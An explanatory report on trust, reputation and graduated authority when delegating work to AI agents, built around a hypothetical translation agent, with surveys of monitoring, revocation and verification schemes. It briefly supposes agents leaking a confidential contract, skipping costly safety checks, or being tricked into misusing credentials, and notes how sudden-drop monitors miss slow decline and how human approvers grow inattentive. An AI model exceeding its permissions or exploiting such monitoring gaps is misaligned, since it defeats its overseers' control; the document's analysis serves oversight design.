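# Trust and reputation in delegating work to AI agents

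## What trust and reputation mean, and how they differ

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps. It uses tools such as a web browser or a file store, and sometimes passes parts of the work to other agents. Firms and private users give agents translations, travel bookings, programming and research. Delegating a task goes further than running a program because the user also gives the agent some authority to decide how to do it. Users can seldom watch every step, so they rely on trust and reputation. Trust is the user's own belief that this agent will do this task properly, while reputation is a public signal of how well the agent has done in the past. People treat the two as the same in ordinary speech, but a user's trust in an agent can differ widely from the agent's reputation at any given time.

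Suppose a firm wants legal contracts translated and is considering Agent K, which has a public score of 96% from 480 successes in 500 jobs. A careful client may still decline to give K a contract, because only 20 of those jobs were legal contracts and K succeeded in 15 of them, or 75%. K succeeded in 465 of the other 480 jobs, or about 97%, so the same client might send it a product brochure without hesitation. The public score correctly summarizes all 500 jobs, but the client needs to judge how well K would translate a legal contract.

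The *delegator* is the person or AI agent that hands over a task, here the firm, and the *delegatee* is the agent that receives it, here K. *Trust* is a delegator's degree of belief that a given agent will do a given task within its stated limits and intended purpose. K would therefore fail if it returned a flawless translation but pasted the confidential contract into an outside website to produce it. A *trust threshold* is the lowest degree of belief at which delegating a particular task is worth the risk. *Reputation* is a public signal of an agent's reliability based on its past work, and the *public record* is the set of individual entries (outcomes, ratings, credentials, test results) behind that signal. K's record is its 500 entries, and its reputation is the 96%. If the firm puts K's chance of a sound contract translation at 75% but requires at least 90%, a threshold that depends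 on what a bad translation would cost, it does not delegate the contract.

A delegator's beliefs are *calibrated* when they match frequencies, so that about 80% of the jobs given 80% confidence succeed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes a general framework for handing tasks to agents, describes calibration more loosely, as a match between the level of trust and the delegatee's true capabilities. A delegator can check the frequency version afterwards by counting, but can satisfy it overall while misjudging a particular kind of job. A delegator who had put 96% on each of K's 500 jobs would have been perfectly calibrated over the whole set and badly overconfident about the contracts in it. One who had put 75% on contracts and 97% on the rest would also have been calibrated, and would have known which jobs to withhold. Calibration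 therefore helps only within a suitable *reference class*, the set of past jobs similar enough to the present one to count as evidence about it.

Calibration also applies to the delegator's view of its own abilities. As Tomašev and colleagues point out, a delegator who knows its abilities may decide to do the task without help, but an AI delegator is prone to misjudging them, since current models tend to be overconfident even when they have their facts wrong.

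### Belief and threshold

The same paper uses the word "trust" for two different things. Tomašev and colleagues first describe trust as the delegator's "degree of belief" that a delegatee can do the task while respecting both its stated constraints and its unstated intent. The delegator forms and revises this belief through monitoring. They then contrast reputation, the public and verifiable history of an agent's reliability, with trust as "the private, context-dependent threshold set by a delegator". They add that an agent with a high overall reputation may still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes task, as in K's case.

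The word "trust" came to cover both a degree of belief and a threshold, probably because both are numbers between 0 and 1 that are private to the delegator. A stronger belief makes a delegator more willing to delegate. If trust were the threshold instead, a delegator with more trust would demand more before delegating, and so delegate less. The paper's claim that higher trust lets a delegator spend less on monitoring and verification makes sense only if trust is the belief.

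The two quantities also change for different reasons. If the firm's next contract is worth ten times as much as the last one, the threshold rises even though K hasn't changed. If K then translates thirty contracts without a fault, the firm's belief rises and the threshold stays the same. A firm that regrets a delegation needs to know which of the two it got wrong, because better evidence about K won't correct a misjudgment of how much harm a failure would do.

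The original paper's loose use of "trust" causes little confusion, since it is usually clear from context whether the word means the belief or the threshold. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone wants to compute either quantity, so this report uses "trust" only for the belief and always calls the threshold a threshold.

Trust and reputation can be blurred in a similar way. Tomašev and colleagues describe graduated authority, the practice of giving an agent wider permissions and lighter checks as trust in it grows. In their account, "low-trust agents" face spending caps and mandatory oversight while "high-reputation agents" work with little intervention, as if both lay on one scale. For routine work, they would give standing permissions to any agent whose reputation score exceeds a set level. That shortcut is defensible where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, because forming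 a considered belief about every agent would be more trouble than the occasional error. In high-stakes domains, they instead want permissions tied to the immediate task and, where appropriate, a human's approval. K shows why this restriction is sensible. With an overall score of 96%, K would pass a 90% threshold and be permitted to do the very job it does badly.

### Where the distinction comes from

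*The Meanings of Trust*, a management research paper, starts from the complaint that scholars don't agree on what the word means, and defines six related types of trust. For delegation, the most influential starting point is a definition that the sociologist Diego Gambetta gave in 1988, quoted in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000). According to Gambetta, when we call someone trustworthy, we imply that the probability of his acting to our benefit, or at least not to our harm, is "high enough for us to consider" cooperating with him. This definition includes both a probability and a threshold for what counts as "high enough". Later writers who cite Gambetta for the idea that trust is subjective probability use only the probability part.

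*Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling (Marsh, 1994), presents a formalism that a programmer can embed in an artificial agent so that the agent makes decisions based on trust. Marsh has since recalled that he settled on numbers because he needed something a computer could work with, and that subjective probability had attracted him. He now doubts that trust is probabilistic at all.

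Castelfranchi and Falcone turned a doubt of that kind into a theory. For them trust is "the mental counter-part of delegation": to rely on someone for part of one's own plan is to hold a set of beliefs about that someone. The delegator believes that the other is able to do the task, that the other will actually do it and persist, and that relying on the other is better than not doing so. Their degree of trust is a product of how strongly the delegator holds the main beliefs:

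degree of trust = belief in opportunity × belief in ability × belief that the agent will do it

Opportunity covers outside conditions, such as whether the source text is legible. The last factor is itself the product of the belief that the agent intends to act and the belief that it will persist. Whether a language-model agent has intentions is an open question, but a delegator can treat this factor as the chance that the agent attempts the task as specified and does not drift from it halfway through.

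Castelfranchi and Falcone were writing against the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that if trust is just a subjective probability then the word adds nothing to the ordinary analysis of risk and should go. They accept the conditional and deny that trust is just a probability. The objection bears on any definition of trust as a degree of belief, including the one adopted here, and it is half right. For the yes-or-no decision, a probability and a threshold are all the firm needs. What the probability consists of starts to matter when the answer is no. Suppose the firm gives opportunity 0.95, ability 0.80 and performance 0.98, for a degree of trust of about 0.74. Swap the first two figures and the product is the same. In the first case K is weak at legal language and the firm should look for another agent or hire a reviewer; in the second the contracts arrive as poor scans, and the firm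 should send clean text. A single number cannot tell it which to do. (The multiplication assumes that the factors are independent, which is doubtful when a poor scan is just what brings out a weakness in legal terms.)

They also distinguish the degree of trust from the willingness to take a risk. Trust comes in degrees, they argue, but the decision to delegate is a yes or no that depends on whether the trust is sufficient. The delegator's attitude to risk helps determine how much is sufficient, and in some cases the possible damage is so great that no probability of success would make the delegation acceptable. This distinction separates two kinds of over-confidence. A firm that sees a 95% chance of K succeeding on its next contract believes more than K's record supports. A firm that correctly puts the chance at 75%, but gives K a contract on which the whole business depends, accepts too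 much risk. Trusting too little also does harm, because the delegator passes over good partners, checks so often that it disrupts the work, and writes instructions so tight that the delegatee cannot use what it knows.

*Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) illustrates the difference with a fire drill in which participants must climb down from a third-floor window on a rope that looks old and worn. A person who thinks the rope might break refuses to use it. In a real fire, with no other way out, the same person would rationally use it. Their estimate of the rope's reliability, which Jøsang calls "reliability trust", is the same in both cases. Their willingness to depend on the rope given the alternatives, or "decision trust", is higher in the fire. In the vocabulary used here, the fire lowers the threshold for relying on the rope without changing the person's trust in it.

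The rope example also shows that trust has a limited meaning in this setting. Philosophers commonly hold that trust involves more than reliance, but they disagree about what the extra factor is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Many of the proposed factors concern the motive of the one who is trusted, whereas delegation as defined here requires no particular motive. For the delegator, Jøsang requires only a "thinking entity", meaning one that can make assessments and decisions from information it receives and from past experience, so AI agents that delegate to other agents can qualify.

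Research on trust has not always separated it clearly from reputation. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007), in a survey of rating systems in online commerce, describe these systems as ways to derive "a trust or reputation score" from the ratings that parties give one another, as though the choice of word made little difference. In a chapter written to complement the survey, Jøsang distinguishes the two with a pair of sentences, "I trust you because of your good reputation" and "I trust you despite your bad reputation". The second makes sense only if trust and reputation are different, because the speaker knows about the bad reputation but gives more weight to private knowledge from direct experience or close acquaintance.

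*MITRA* (Staab and Muller, 2010), a general scheme for comparing the many existing computer science models of trust, divides the process into finer steps. The delegator makes observations, evaluates them as evidence for or against the agent, combines the evaluations into a trust belief, turns the belief into a trust intention, and acts. Suppose the firm sees that a contract K translated has the wrong liability cap (observation). After checking that the error was not in the source text, the firm counts it as a failure by K (evaluation). It lowers its estimate of K for contracts (belief), decides to send K no more contracts above a certain value (intention), and gives today's contract to a human translator (act).

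Belief and intention are kept separate because a delegator may sensibly intend something that its belief alone would not justify. Staab and Muller mention a delegator that sets aside its bad experiences and extends trust in advance, to give the other party a chance to change. They also insist that every item in the chain be labelled with the context in which it holds and how uncertain it is. K's public score has neither label, so a reader can't tell from it that it comes mostly from work other than contracts, or that the figure for contracts rests on only 20 jobs.

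### What a reputation is, and what follows when the raters are wrong

People agree less about what reputation means than about what trust means. To see why the definition matters, suppose that 30 of K's 480 recorded successes were actually failures, because the clients could not read the target language and approved faulty translations in good faith. K then succeeded in only 450 of 500 jobs, or 90%. What is its reputation?

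Tomašev and colleagues treat reputation as a verifiable history of what the agent did. On that view, the published 96% misstates K's reputation, and the remedy is to check and correct the entries. The position is attractive where outcomes are easy to verify, as with code that either passes its tests or doesn't, but it is harder to hold for translation. The tamper-proof ledger the paper describes would store the quality of each output "as judged by the delegator", so the history would include opinions from the start. Preventing later changes to an entry doesn't ensure that it was true when the client wrote it.

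An older and more everyday view treats reputation as shared opinion. Jøsang (2009), in a set of lecture slides, describes it as what people generally say or believe about someone, and expresses it as the average of everyone's reliability trust. He notes that it need not be objective, and that people can pass it on without adopting it themselves. For *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to assess the trust between a professor and a prospective doctoral student. Their instructions drew the same contrast, basing trust on individual judgement and reputation on a group's shared opinion. If this is right, K's reputation really is 96%, because that is what clients believe, even though they are wrong. K's competitors lose work because of the 96% figure whether or not K deserves it, and finding the 30 bad translations changes K's reputation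 only once enough people hear of them.

In MITRA, Staab and Muller treat reputation as one agent's estimate of what a group's shared opinion might be. K then has as many reputations as there are delegators estimating it. An estimate can mislead the firm because the clients may be wrong about K or because the firm may be wrong about what the clients think. A credibility filter screens incoming reports for lies, half-truths and honest errors, including praise that a party arranges for itself or its friends and attacks on a competitor. When the firm forms its own trust belief, a second filter adjusts for raters whose standards it does not share. The scheme deliberately omits this adjustment when the firm estimates K's reputation, because the estimate concerns the group's opinion, whatever standards its members use. The firm would exclude the 30 mistaken approvals only if it knew, or could guess,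 that those clients were unable to judge the work.

Staab and Muller also warn that several of the opinions a delegator combines may be based on the same observed job. A delegator who counts them as separate evidence will give that job too much weight. The risk is greatest when reputation spreads as Jøsang describes, through people repeating what they have heard, because more people then give opinions than have checked anything themselves.

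Each of the three views has some merit. The factual one suits a delegator who wants to predict K's next job, the shared-opinion one suits someone who wants to know why K is getting so much work, and MITRA's is the most realistic about what any single delegator can know. For placing a task, it is most useful to separate the entries, which can be true or false, from reputation, the signal that someone computes from them and publishes. False entries make that signal misleading, however careful the computation. A delegator's private opinion about how far to believe the entries is then part of its trust in the agent and needs no separate name.

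### Trust and reputation compared

| | Trust | Reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | One delegator, privately | No one in particular; everyone who looks sees the same signal |
| About which task | One task under particular conditions, such as this contract | Usually the whole mix of past jobs, unless the publisher breaks the score down |
| From what evidence | The delegator's own monitoring, together with the public record and what others report | Entries from many clients, testers and certifiers |
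| How fast it changes | Possibly at once, after a single serious failure | Slowly for an agent with a long record, if each entry has equal weight |
| Who can corrupt it | A delegatee that deceives the delegator; a delegator that checks carelessly | Raters who lie; an agent that accepts only easy jobs; whoever keeps the record |

Trust can change faster than reputation because a public score averages over many jobs. If K fails at one more contract, its public score drops from 96.0% to 95.8%, which no one would notice, while its success rate on contracts drops from 75% to about 71%. A firm that saw the failure, and knows that K invented a clause, may lower its own estimate of K much further. This can be an overreaction. Tomašev and colleagues note that people's trust in automation is fragile and that they withdraw it quickly after an unexpected error, which can mean abandoning a good agent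 over a single mistake. Reputation can also change quickly if the publisher of a score gives recent jobs more weight. Tomašev and colleagues envisage systems that cancel an agent's permissions when its score suddenly drops.

Jøsang observes that personal experience typically carries more weight than second-hand reports. Staab and Muller explain that a delegator's own observations can be wrong only if its means of observation are faulty, whereas someone else's report can also be wrong because the sender is dishonest or incompetent. But a single delegator has usually seen only a few jobs, while the public record may hold hundreds.

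Some delegators have no past experience to weigh. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) argues that most systems now sold as agentic treat each interaction as if it were the first, with no lasting memory of how the other party behaved. The paper doesn't base this claim on a survey, and developers can add such a memory. But an AI delegator without one can base its trust only on the public record, so anyone who corrupts that record can also mislead the delegator about whom to trust.

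### Four combinations

Trust and reputation can each be high or low, so a delegator may be in any of four positions. "Low" trust here means trust too low for the task.

High reputation goes with high trust when the new job resembles most of the old ones. The firm has a product brochure to translate, K has succeeded in about 97% of its work outside contracts, and the firm's own experience with K, if any, is consistent with that record. A light check is enough, and reading the record more closely isn't worth the effort.

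K's contracts are an example of high reputation and low trust. The firm believes that K would succeed three times in four, which is not often enough for a document that the parties will sign. The same 75% might be enough for a rough version that the firm reads internally to decide which of fifty contracts need a lawyer's attention, because an error there would do much less harm.

High trust with low reputation, Jøsang's "despite" case, arises where the delegator has good private evidence. Dignum and Dignum give the example of a customer who distrusts car salespeople in general but trusts one who has given them reliable information and a good outcome every time they have dealt with each other. An AI agent's bad reputation may be undeserved from the start. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a trustworthy agent could faithfully carry out a client's malicious instructions and take the blame in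 its public record. Suppose this happened to a rival of K after a client used it to produce forged invoices, and that the firm's lawyers have checked sixty of the rival's contract translations over the past year and found two faults. The firm has reason to keep using the rival for contracts, but also to ask why it did not query or refuse the forgeries. Tomašev and colleagues expect a well-designed agent to do so, and a flaw of that kind would not appear in sixty honest contracts.

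When trust and reputation are both low, the decision is usually easy. If an agent has succeeded in only 300 of 500 jobs, and the firm has no experience of its own to offset that record, the firm passes it over unless the task is trivial. A new agent with no record has no reputation of its own, which is different from having a bad one. Jøsang cites work by the economist Steven Tadelis showing that a member of a group starts out with the group's reputation, so a new agent has an advantage or a handicap before it has done any work, depending on how well regarded its developer is. A firm that wants better evidence can give the agent a small job whose failure would do little harm and see how it performs.

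## Setting the trust a task requires and the authority it earns

The 90% that the firm requires for a contract follows from what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose a good translation leaves the firm better off by G and a bad one costs it L, while keeping the job back changes nothing. If p is the firm's degree of belief that K will succeed, delegating is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when

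p > L / (G + L)

For a contract with G = $100 and L = $900, the threshold is 0.90. For a marketing text with G = $40 and L = $60, it is 0.60. K's 75% on contracts is below the contract threshold, but its rate of about 97% on other work is well above the marketing threshold. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. A bigger contract raises it because the possible loss grows while the benefit of a cheap translation hardly does. If both grew tenfold, the threshold would stay at 0.90.

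Withholding the job from K is rarely worth exactly zero. If the firm could gain $40 by using a human translator instead, K's expected value has to exceed $40, and the threshold rises to 0.94. If withholding the job would make the firm miss a deadline and lose $200, the threshold falls to 0.70, and K becomes worth using even for contracts. The old rope in the fire is a similar case, because not using it would be worse.

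In 1990, the sociologist James Coleman modeled the decision to trust as depending on expected gain and loss. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how network marketing recruiters exploit this by presenting the downside of recruiting friends and family as a benefit, so that joining looks rational. A seller of AI agents could similarly understate the potential loss, L, so it helps for a firm to settle its own figures before hearing the sales pitch.

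### What a check is worth

Now suppose the firm can buy a $10 check that catches 80% of failures, and that a caught failure costs nothing more. Only one failure in five then costs $900, so the average failure costs $180. Checked delegation is worth 100p − 180(1 − p) − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.679. K, at 75%, now qualifies, and the firm makes an average of $20 per contract with the check instead of losing $150 without it.

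The check saves 720(1 − p) dollars on average, so it is worth its $10 cost until p reaches 0.986. When p is between 0.90 and 0.986, delegating without a check is better than not delegating, but worse than delegating with one. At 0.95, an unchecked contract earns the firm $50 and a checked one $76. For the marketing text, the same check is worth its cost only until p reaches 0.79, so K can do that work unchecked.

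*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies the same choice for an employee who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check, or delegate it without checking. In its more detailed model, the employee decides how hard to check, with diminishing returns, and has to redo whatever turns out wrong, perhaps failing again. The paper proves that a tiny difference in someone's ability to find errors can switch them abruptly from one option to another. The firm's best choice switches in a similar way. With K at 75%, the firm loses $2.50 per contract if its reviewer catches 70% of failures, so it should keep its contracts. If the reviewer catches 72%, the firm earns $2 per contract and should send them all.

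Huang and colleagues also separate the employee's interests from the employer's. Suppose a bad contract causes the employee who sent it $40 worth of trouble, and checking takes $10 worth of the employee's effort. At K's 75%, the check saves the employee $8 on average and the firm $180. Even a diligent employee who judges K correctly will skip the check, because the effort outweighs the trouble it saves them.

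The 80% is an assumption, and people may catch far less. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. The website Hyrax describes an Anthropic test in which human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier stopped 89%. The human rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the check would lower the contract threshold only from 0.90 to 0.897. That rate can't be applied directly to translation, because approving commands is a different job from reading a translation and Anthropic was arguing for its own classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence of inattention, because most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine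 commands.

A firm can measure its own catch rate by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer finds. In *The Digital Apprentice*, a design for agents that earn their autonomy, Weber and Taneja (2026) recommend running these seeded checks periodically. If the firm's lawyer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is about 60%. K then needs about 80% to be worth using on contracts, so its 75% is no longer enough. The lawyer's catch rate may also decline over the years. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu argues that people who delegate repeatedly can lose the practice their judgment depends on. The survey he cites links frequent use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking but did not study delegation itself.

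### Irreversible, hidden and rare losses

A check saves money only if it finds the failure in time. If the firm's lawyer reads K's translation before the parties sign, a wrong liability cap can simply be corrected. After they sign, finding the error may save little of the $900. So a check that comes after an irreversible step barely lowers the threshold, however many errors it finds. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to ask for explicit confirmation before taking an irreversible action. If a reversible part of a job fails, they would let the system automatically reassign it to another agent, but if the part is irreversible and critical, they want the work to stop or a human to take over.

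Security researchers often express such stakes as a risk score. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on agent security, defines an action's risk as the highest of three scores: how confidential the data are, how hard the action is to undo, and how far the damage could spread. An agent may act only if that risk is below the system's current trust. Because the rule uses the highest score instead of an average, work with a confidential source text still counts as risky even if the resulting draft is easy to correct. But the rule ignores the action's benefit, so the decision would be the same whether the benefit was $100 or $10,000.

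Someone else can bear part of the loss. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in a delegation chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. If K's operator committed to repaying $500 of each $900 loss, the threshold for unchecked contracts would fall to 0.80.

Checks on results that are hard to verify cost more, catch fewer failures, or both. A program can compare the dates and sums in two versions of a contract for almost nothing, but it takes a bilingual lawyer to judge whether a duty to use "best efforts" has survived translation. If the lawyer charges $80 and catches 80% of failures, checked delegation breaks even only at a belief of 0.929. Unchecked delegation already pays above 0.90, so the check is not the best choice at any level of belief unless it costs less than $72. Tomašev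 and colleagues propose that the delegator split a task until the available tests can verify each part. This works for figures and dates but helps little with a term whose meaning depends on the whole document.

Rare large losses are the hardest to account for, because L is an average over all the ways of failing. Suppose one in a hundred bad contract translations leads to a $100,000 lawsuit and the rest cost $900 each. The average loss is then $1,891, and the threshold rises to 0.95. K's record would probably not reveal this risk, since there is only about a 5% chance that any of its five failed contracts would have led to such a lawsuit. The check helps only if it catches the errors that lead to lawsuits as readily as ordinary ones. A firm that a single lawsuit would bankrupt also shouldn't rely on the average, because it wouldn't survive to collect the gains from later contracts. It should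 limit the loss directly, by insuring against it or keeping its largest contracts away from K.

### Making a first delegation possible

Trust thresholds create a problem for new agents. If every delegator waits until it trusts an agent enough, a new agent never does the work that would let anyone judge it. *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2011) treats this as a problem of control. A delegator with too little trust can still delegate if it changes the agent's incentives or monitors its work.

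Their agents choose between high and low effort, and high effort costs them more. The delegator has five options:

- It can delegate simply, paying a fixed amount whatever happens.
- It can offer a contract that pays by outcome, designed so that the agent does best by choosing the effort the delegator wants.
- It can pay to monitor the agent and reward the effort it sees.
- It can count the effect on the agent's reputation as part of the incentive.
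- It can abstain.

The delegator works out the best contract for each candidate under each option, then picks the candidate and contract with the highest expected value, or abstains if none is better than abstaining.

In this model, a reputation is valuable because it affects the price an agent can charge. Delegators compare agents by multiplying their chance of failure by their price, so a less reliable agent must charge less. If the competitive value of that product is 0.1, an agent with a 90% reputation can charge 1.0, and a bad report that lowers its reputation to 85% cuts its price to 0.67. The delegator points to that prospective loss and pays correspondingly less itself. An agent with no competitors does not face this loss.

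Burnett and colleagues simulated 40 delegators and 500 agents over 500 rounds. The agents came from five hidden types, from reliable to random, and the participants met in temporary groups of ten that lasted five rounds. Participants left at random, and newcomers replaced them. A success added 12 to the delegator's payoff, a failure subtracted 1, abstaining left it unchanged, and monitoring subtracted 2. Delegators averaged 1.8 per round with simple delegation. With outcome-based contracts and no monitoring, they averaged about zero, because they could not learn how each agent performed at each level of effort. Allowing monitoring raised the average to about 2.4 by the end, and adding reputational incentives raised it to about 3.6. Delegators monitored heavily at first and less as they learned, but they never stopped entirely because new agents kept arriving.

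The result adds to the value of the firm's $10 check, because Burnett and colleagues count what the delegator learns from monitoring for its next decision, whereas the sum above includes only the failures caught today. Checking a new agent can therefore be worthwhile even when those failures alone would not justify the price. However, the simulated stakes were very forgiving. Once the delegator has paid for high effort, its threshold for simple delegation is only about 0.31, so the experiment shows little about contracts that need 0.90. The averages also cover only delegators, and part of their gain from reputational incentives probably came from paying agents less.

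Users of Claude Code seem to relax their monitoring in a similar way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, an account of a study by Anthropic, reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. They still monitor the agent, but focus their effort on moments when something looks wrong.

Reputational incentives are harder to carry over to AI. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) cautions that agents do not inherently respond to reputation or penalties as human decision makers do. But K's operator loses money when K's reputation falls, and it decides which model to run and how much computing time to spend on each contract. These decisions are close to the choice of effort in the simulation. An incentive aimed at the operator may work if the operator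 can improve K. Monitoring does not have this limitation, because the delegator learns from it even if the agent does not respond to incentives.

### Graduated authority

Delegators can grant an agent graduated authority, between full authority and none. Tomašev and colleagues don't specify how high an agent's spending cap should be at each level of trust, but delegators can calculate it from the threshold formula. If the gain is fixed at $100, an unchecked job is worth delegating as long as the possible loss, in dollars, is below 100p / (1 − p).

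| Belief that the agent will succeed | Largest loss worth risking unchecked | Largest loss worth risking with the $10 check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | $300 | $1,300 |
| 0.90 | $900 | $4,000 |
| 0.97 | $3,233 | $14,500 |
| 0.99 | $9,900 | $44,500 |

The formula would give an agent at 0.99 three times the cap of one at 0.97, yet a delegator needs a long record to tell them apart. Real caps should therefore rise more slowly than the formula allows. A later section covers how the delegator estimates p.

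The duration of a permission matters as much as its size. For routine work, Tomašev and colleagues accept standing permissions, which carry over from one job to the next, but in high-stakes fields such as healthcare they want just-in-time permissions, which expire with the task. With a just-in-time permission, K could open one contract for one afternoon and would lose access on delivery. However well K translates, an outsider may trick it into misusing its credentials, and it can do less damage if they have expired. For the same reason, an agent that passes on part of its work should pass on only the access that part requires. If K asks another agent to check terminology, K should give it access to the glossary but not the contract.

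Authority can also differ from skill to skill, which suits K well. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) assigns each skill one of four levels. At the lowest level, the agent only drafts; at the second, a human approves each draft; at the third, the agent acts while a human inspects a sample; and at the highest, the agent acts freely and humans audit the work afterwards. A sales agent might qualify leads at the highest level and negotiate contracts at the lowest. Agents cannot change their own levels, and legal commitments always require human approval, however well the agent does elsewhere. The design does not specify how results should move a skill from one level to another.

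Under Weber and Taneja's promotion rule, an agent moves up if humans corrected its work less often in the latest batch than three batches earlier, the correction rate is below a fixed ceiling, and a human signs off. An automatic quality scorer, where one exists, must also agree. Taken literally, the rule would block an agent that had needed no corrections in either batch, because its correction rate could not fall. Weber and Taneja acknowledge a more serious weakness, that a low correction rate may mean only that the reviewer has stopped reading carefully. They would use the seeded checks to monitor the reviewer as well. Their small pilot tested how to restore the quality of an agent's answers when the topic changed, so it provides no evidence about promotion.

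Even a very reliable agent should not receive every permission. Mateescu holds that delegation is legitimate only when the user has actually authorized it, within limits such as spending caps, and can revise or revoke it. Accepting a platform's default settings does not count as authorization. Tomašev and colleagues want safety checks that no agent can bypass for whole classes of work, such as financial transactions, because agents that compete on price and speed have a reason to skip costly checks.

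### Public score or private belief

In this scheme, standing permissions depend on the public score, while caps and oversight depend mainly on the delegator's trust. Tomašev and colleagues don't explain this division, but some of it makes sense.

The public score is easy to consult and the same for everyone, so an operator can see why its agent was refused and an auditor can verify the decision. It also works between parties that have never met. But it covers the wrong mix of jobs and may be easy to manipulate. How much this matters depends on the threshold. Marketing texts need 0.60, so K would still qualify even if its score of 96% overstated its ability by thirty points. Contracts need 0.90, so an overstatement of seven points is enough to qualify K wrongly, and the actual overstatement is twenty-one points. A public score is therefore a reasonable basis for standing permissions only where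 the threshold is low.

The delegator's own trust is the better basis for value caps and oversight because it concerns the right task. But it may rest on only a few jobs, and an agent cannot easily contest a belief it cannot see. Two departments of the same firm may treat K differently for no good reason. These drawbacks are worth accepting when a mistake is expensive. A firm can reduce them by writing down the estimate and the evidence behind each cap.

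Letting "high-reputation agents" work with minimal intervention is the doubtful part of the scheme, because it is safe only for work similar to what earned the reputation. The firm can reasonably use a public score to decide which agents to consider for a contract, but it should reduce its checks based only on its own estimate of how far it can trust the agent with contracts.

### Taking authority back

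Revocation needs different treatment, because a warning is useful even from an imperfect source. If K fails badly for other clients, a drop in its public score can alert the firm before K fails there too. Tomašev and colleagues would invalidate an agent's credentials immediately, throughout the chain of delegation, when its score drops suddenly or a detector flags suspicious behavior. They also warn that a delegator may report false failures to drive a competitor's agent out of the market. Automatic revocation would strengthen that attack, since a burst of false reports could stop a good agent everywhere in the middle of its work. Except for dangerous actions, it seems better to respond to a falling score by suspending new permissions and starting a review.

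*AgentCap* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do as they run, revokes an agent's permissions based on its conduct. An agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. Each anomaly, such as an attempt at a forbidden action, cuts the score by 30%, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Three anomalies in a row lower the score to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. The agent loses permission to write data after the second and goes into a sandbox, an isolated environment, after the third. After a single anomaly, an agent needs 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8.

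That severity suits an agent that someone may have hijacked, but the score is not a degree of belief in the sense used here, so comparing it with L / (G + L) would be a mistake. If exactly one action in 25 were anomalous, the score would settle into a cycle between about 0.33 and 0.48, although 96% of the agent's actions were normal. The outcome also depends heavily on the settings. Across 23 configurations, the agent reached the sandbox after between one and ten anomalies.

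A trigger that responds only to sudden drops misses slow decline. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules in simulation. The sudden-drop rule lowers an agent's authority at once if a combined score of trust, stability and risk falls by more than 0.10 in one step, and raises it only after three good readings in a row. The slower rule waits for three readings below a set level before lowering authority. In 100 simulated runs, the agent's condition worsened for 20 steps. When the decline was abrupt, the sudden-drop rule left the agent with too much authority for an average of 0.8 of those steps, compared with 9.8 under the slower rule. When the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 steps, the sudden-drop rule rarely fired, and the agent kept too much authority for 15.9 to 18.9 steps, while the slower rule stayed near 10.

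The data were synthetic and no real agent took part, but the failure follows from the rule itself, because a decline in small enough steps never triggers it. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a trigger based on the level of the score, which they have not tested. The threshold formula gives a level for that trigger. Even with the check, the firm loses money on contracts when its belief in K falls below 0.679. If the firm used K's success rate on contracts as its belief, three more failures in a row would lower that belief from 75% to 65% and end K's contract work, while K's public score would still be 95.4%.

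## Making a public record from verified work

Anyone who computes K's public score or its success rate on contracts uses entries that someone else wrote. Tomašev and colleagues propose a way to turn a finished job into such an entry, though they did not build or test it. Suppose the firm has its $10 check in place. It gives K a supply contract to translate by Friday and forbids K to send the text to any outside service.

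### From a finished job to an entry

Before the work starts, the firm and K agree on how the firm will monitor K and what evidence will count as success. Much of what a stranger can check later depends on this agreement. K also puts up a financial stake. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out when set conditions are met, holds the stake and the firm's payment in escrow.

The firm can monitor K's process or wait for the result. If it only waits, it won't find out that K pasted the contract into a website before delivering a flawless translation. A stranger who sees the log afterwards can check the order and timing of events, provided K signed each one as it happened. But the firm won't publish a confidential contract, so the stranger can't compare the translation with the original. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs here, which show that someone ran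 a given program correctly on certain data without revealing the data. Such a proof is strong evidence for an accounting calculation but much weaker for a translation, because a program can run exactly as written and still mistranslate a clause.

The firm can then verify the translation by inspecting it, hiring an outside auditor, or relying on a cryptographic proof where one is possible. It can also set up a verification game, in which several agents judge the work and those in the majority earn a reward. The game needs no trusted judge, but it rewards agents for agreeing, whether or not they are right. Three checkers built on the same model may all misread a clause in the same way and collect the reward. Checkers that share a model would be hard to avoid in practice, since *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of 30 prominent agents run on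 GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A stranger who knows how the firm verified the work can give more weight to a named bilingual lawyer than to a majority of unknown agents.

If the translation passes, the firm issues a signed receipt stating that K completed the task on a given date and to a given specification. Only the holder of the firm's secret key could have produced that signature for that text, so a stranger can confirm that the receipt came from the firm and that nobody has changed it. The stranger can't confirm that the firm's lawyer read the translation carefully. And if the specification required only a complete English text by Friday, the receipt would be accurate even if K got the liability cap wrong.

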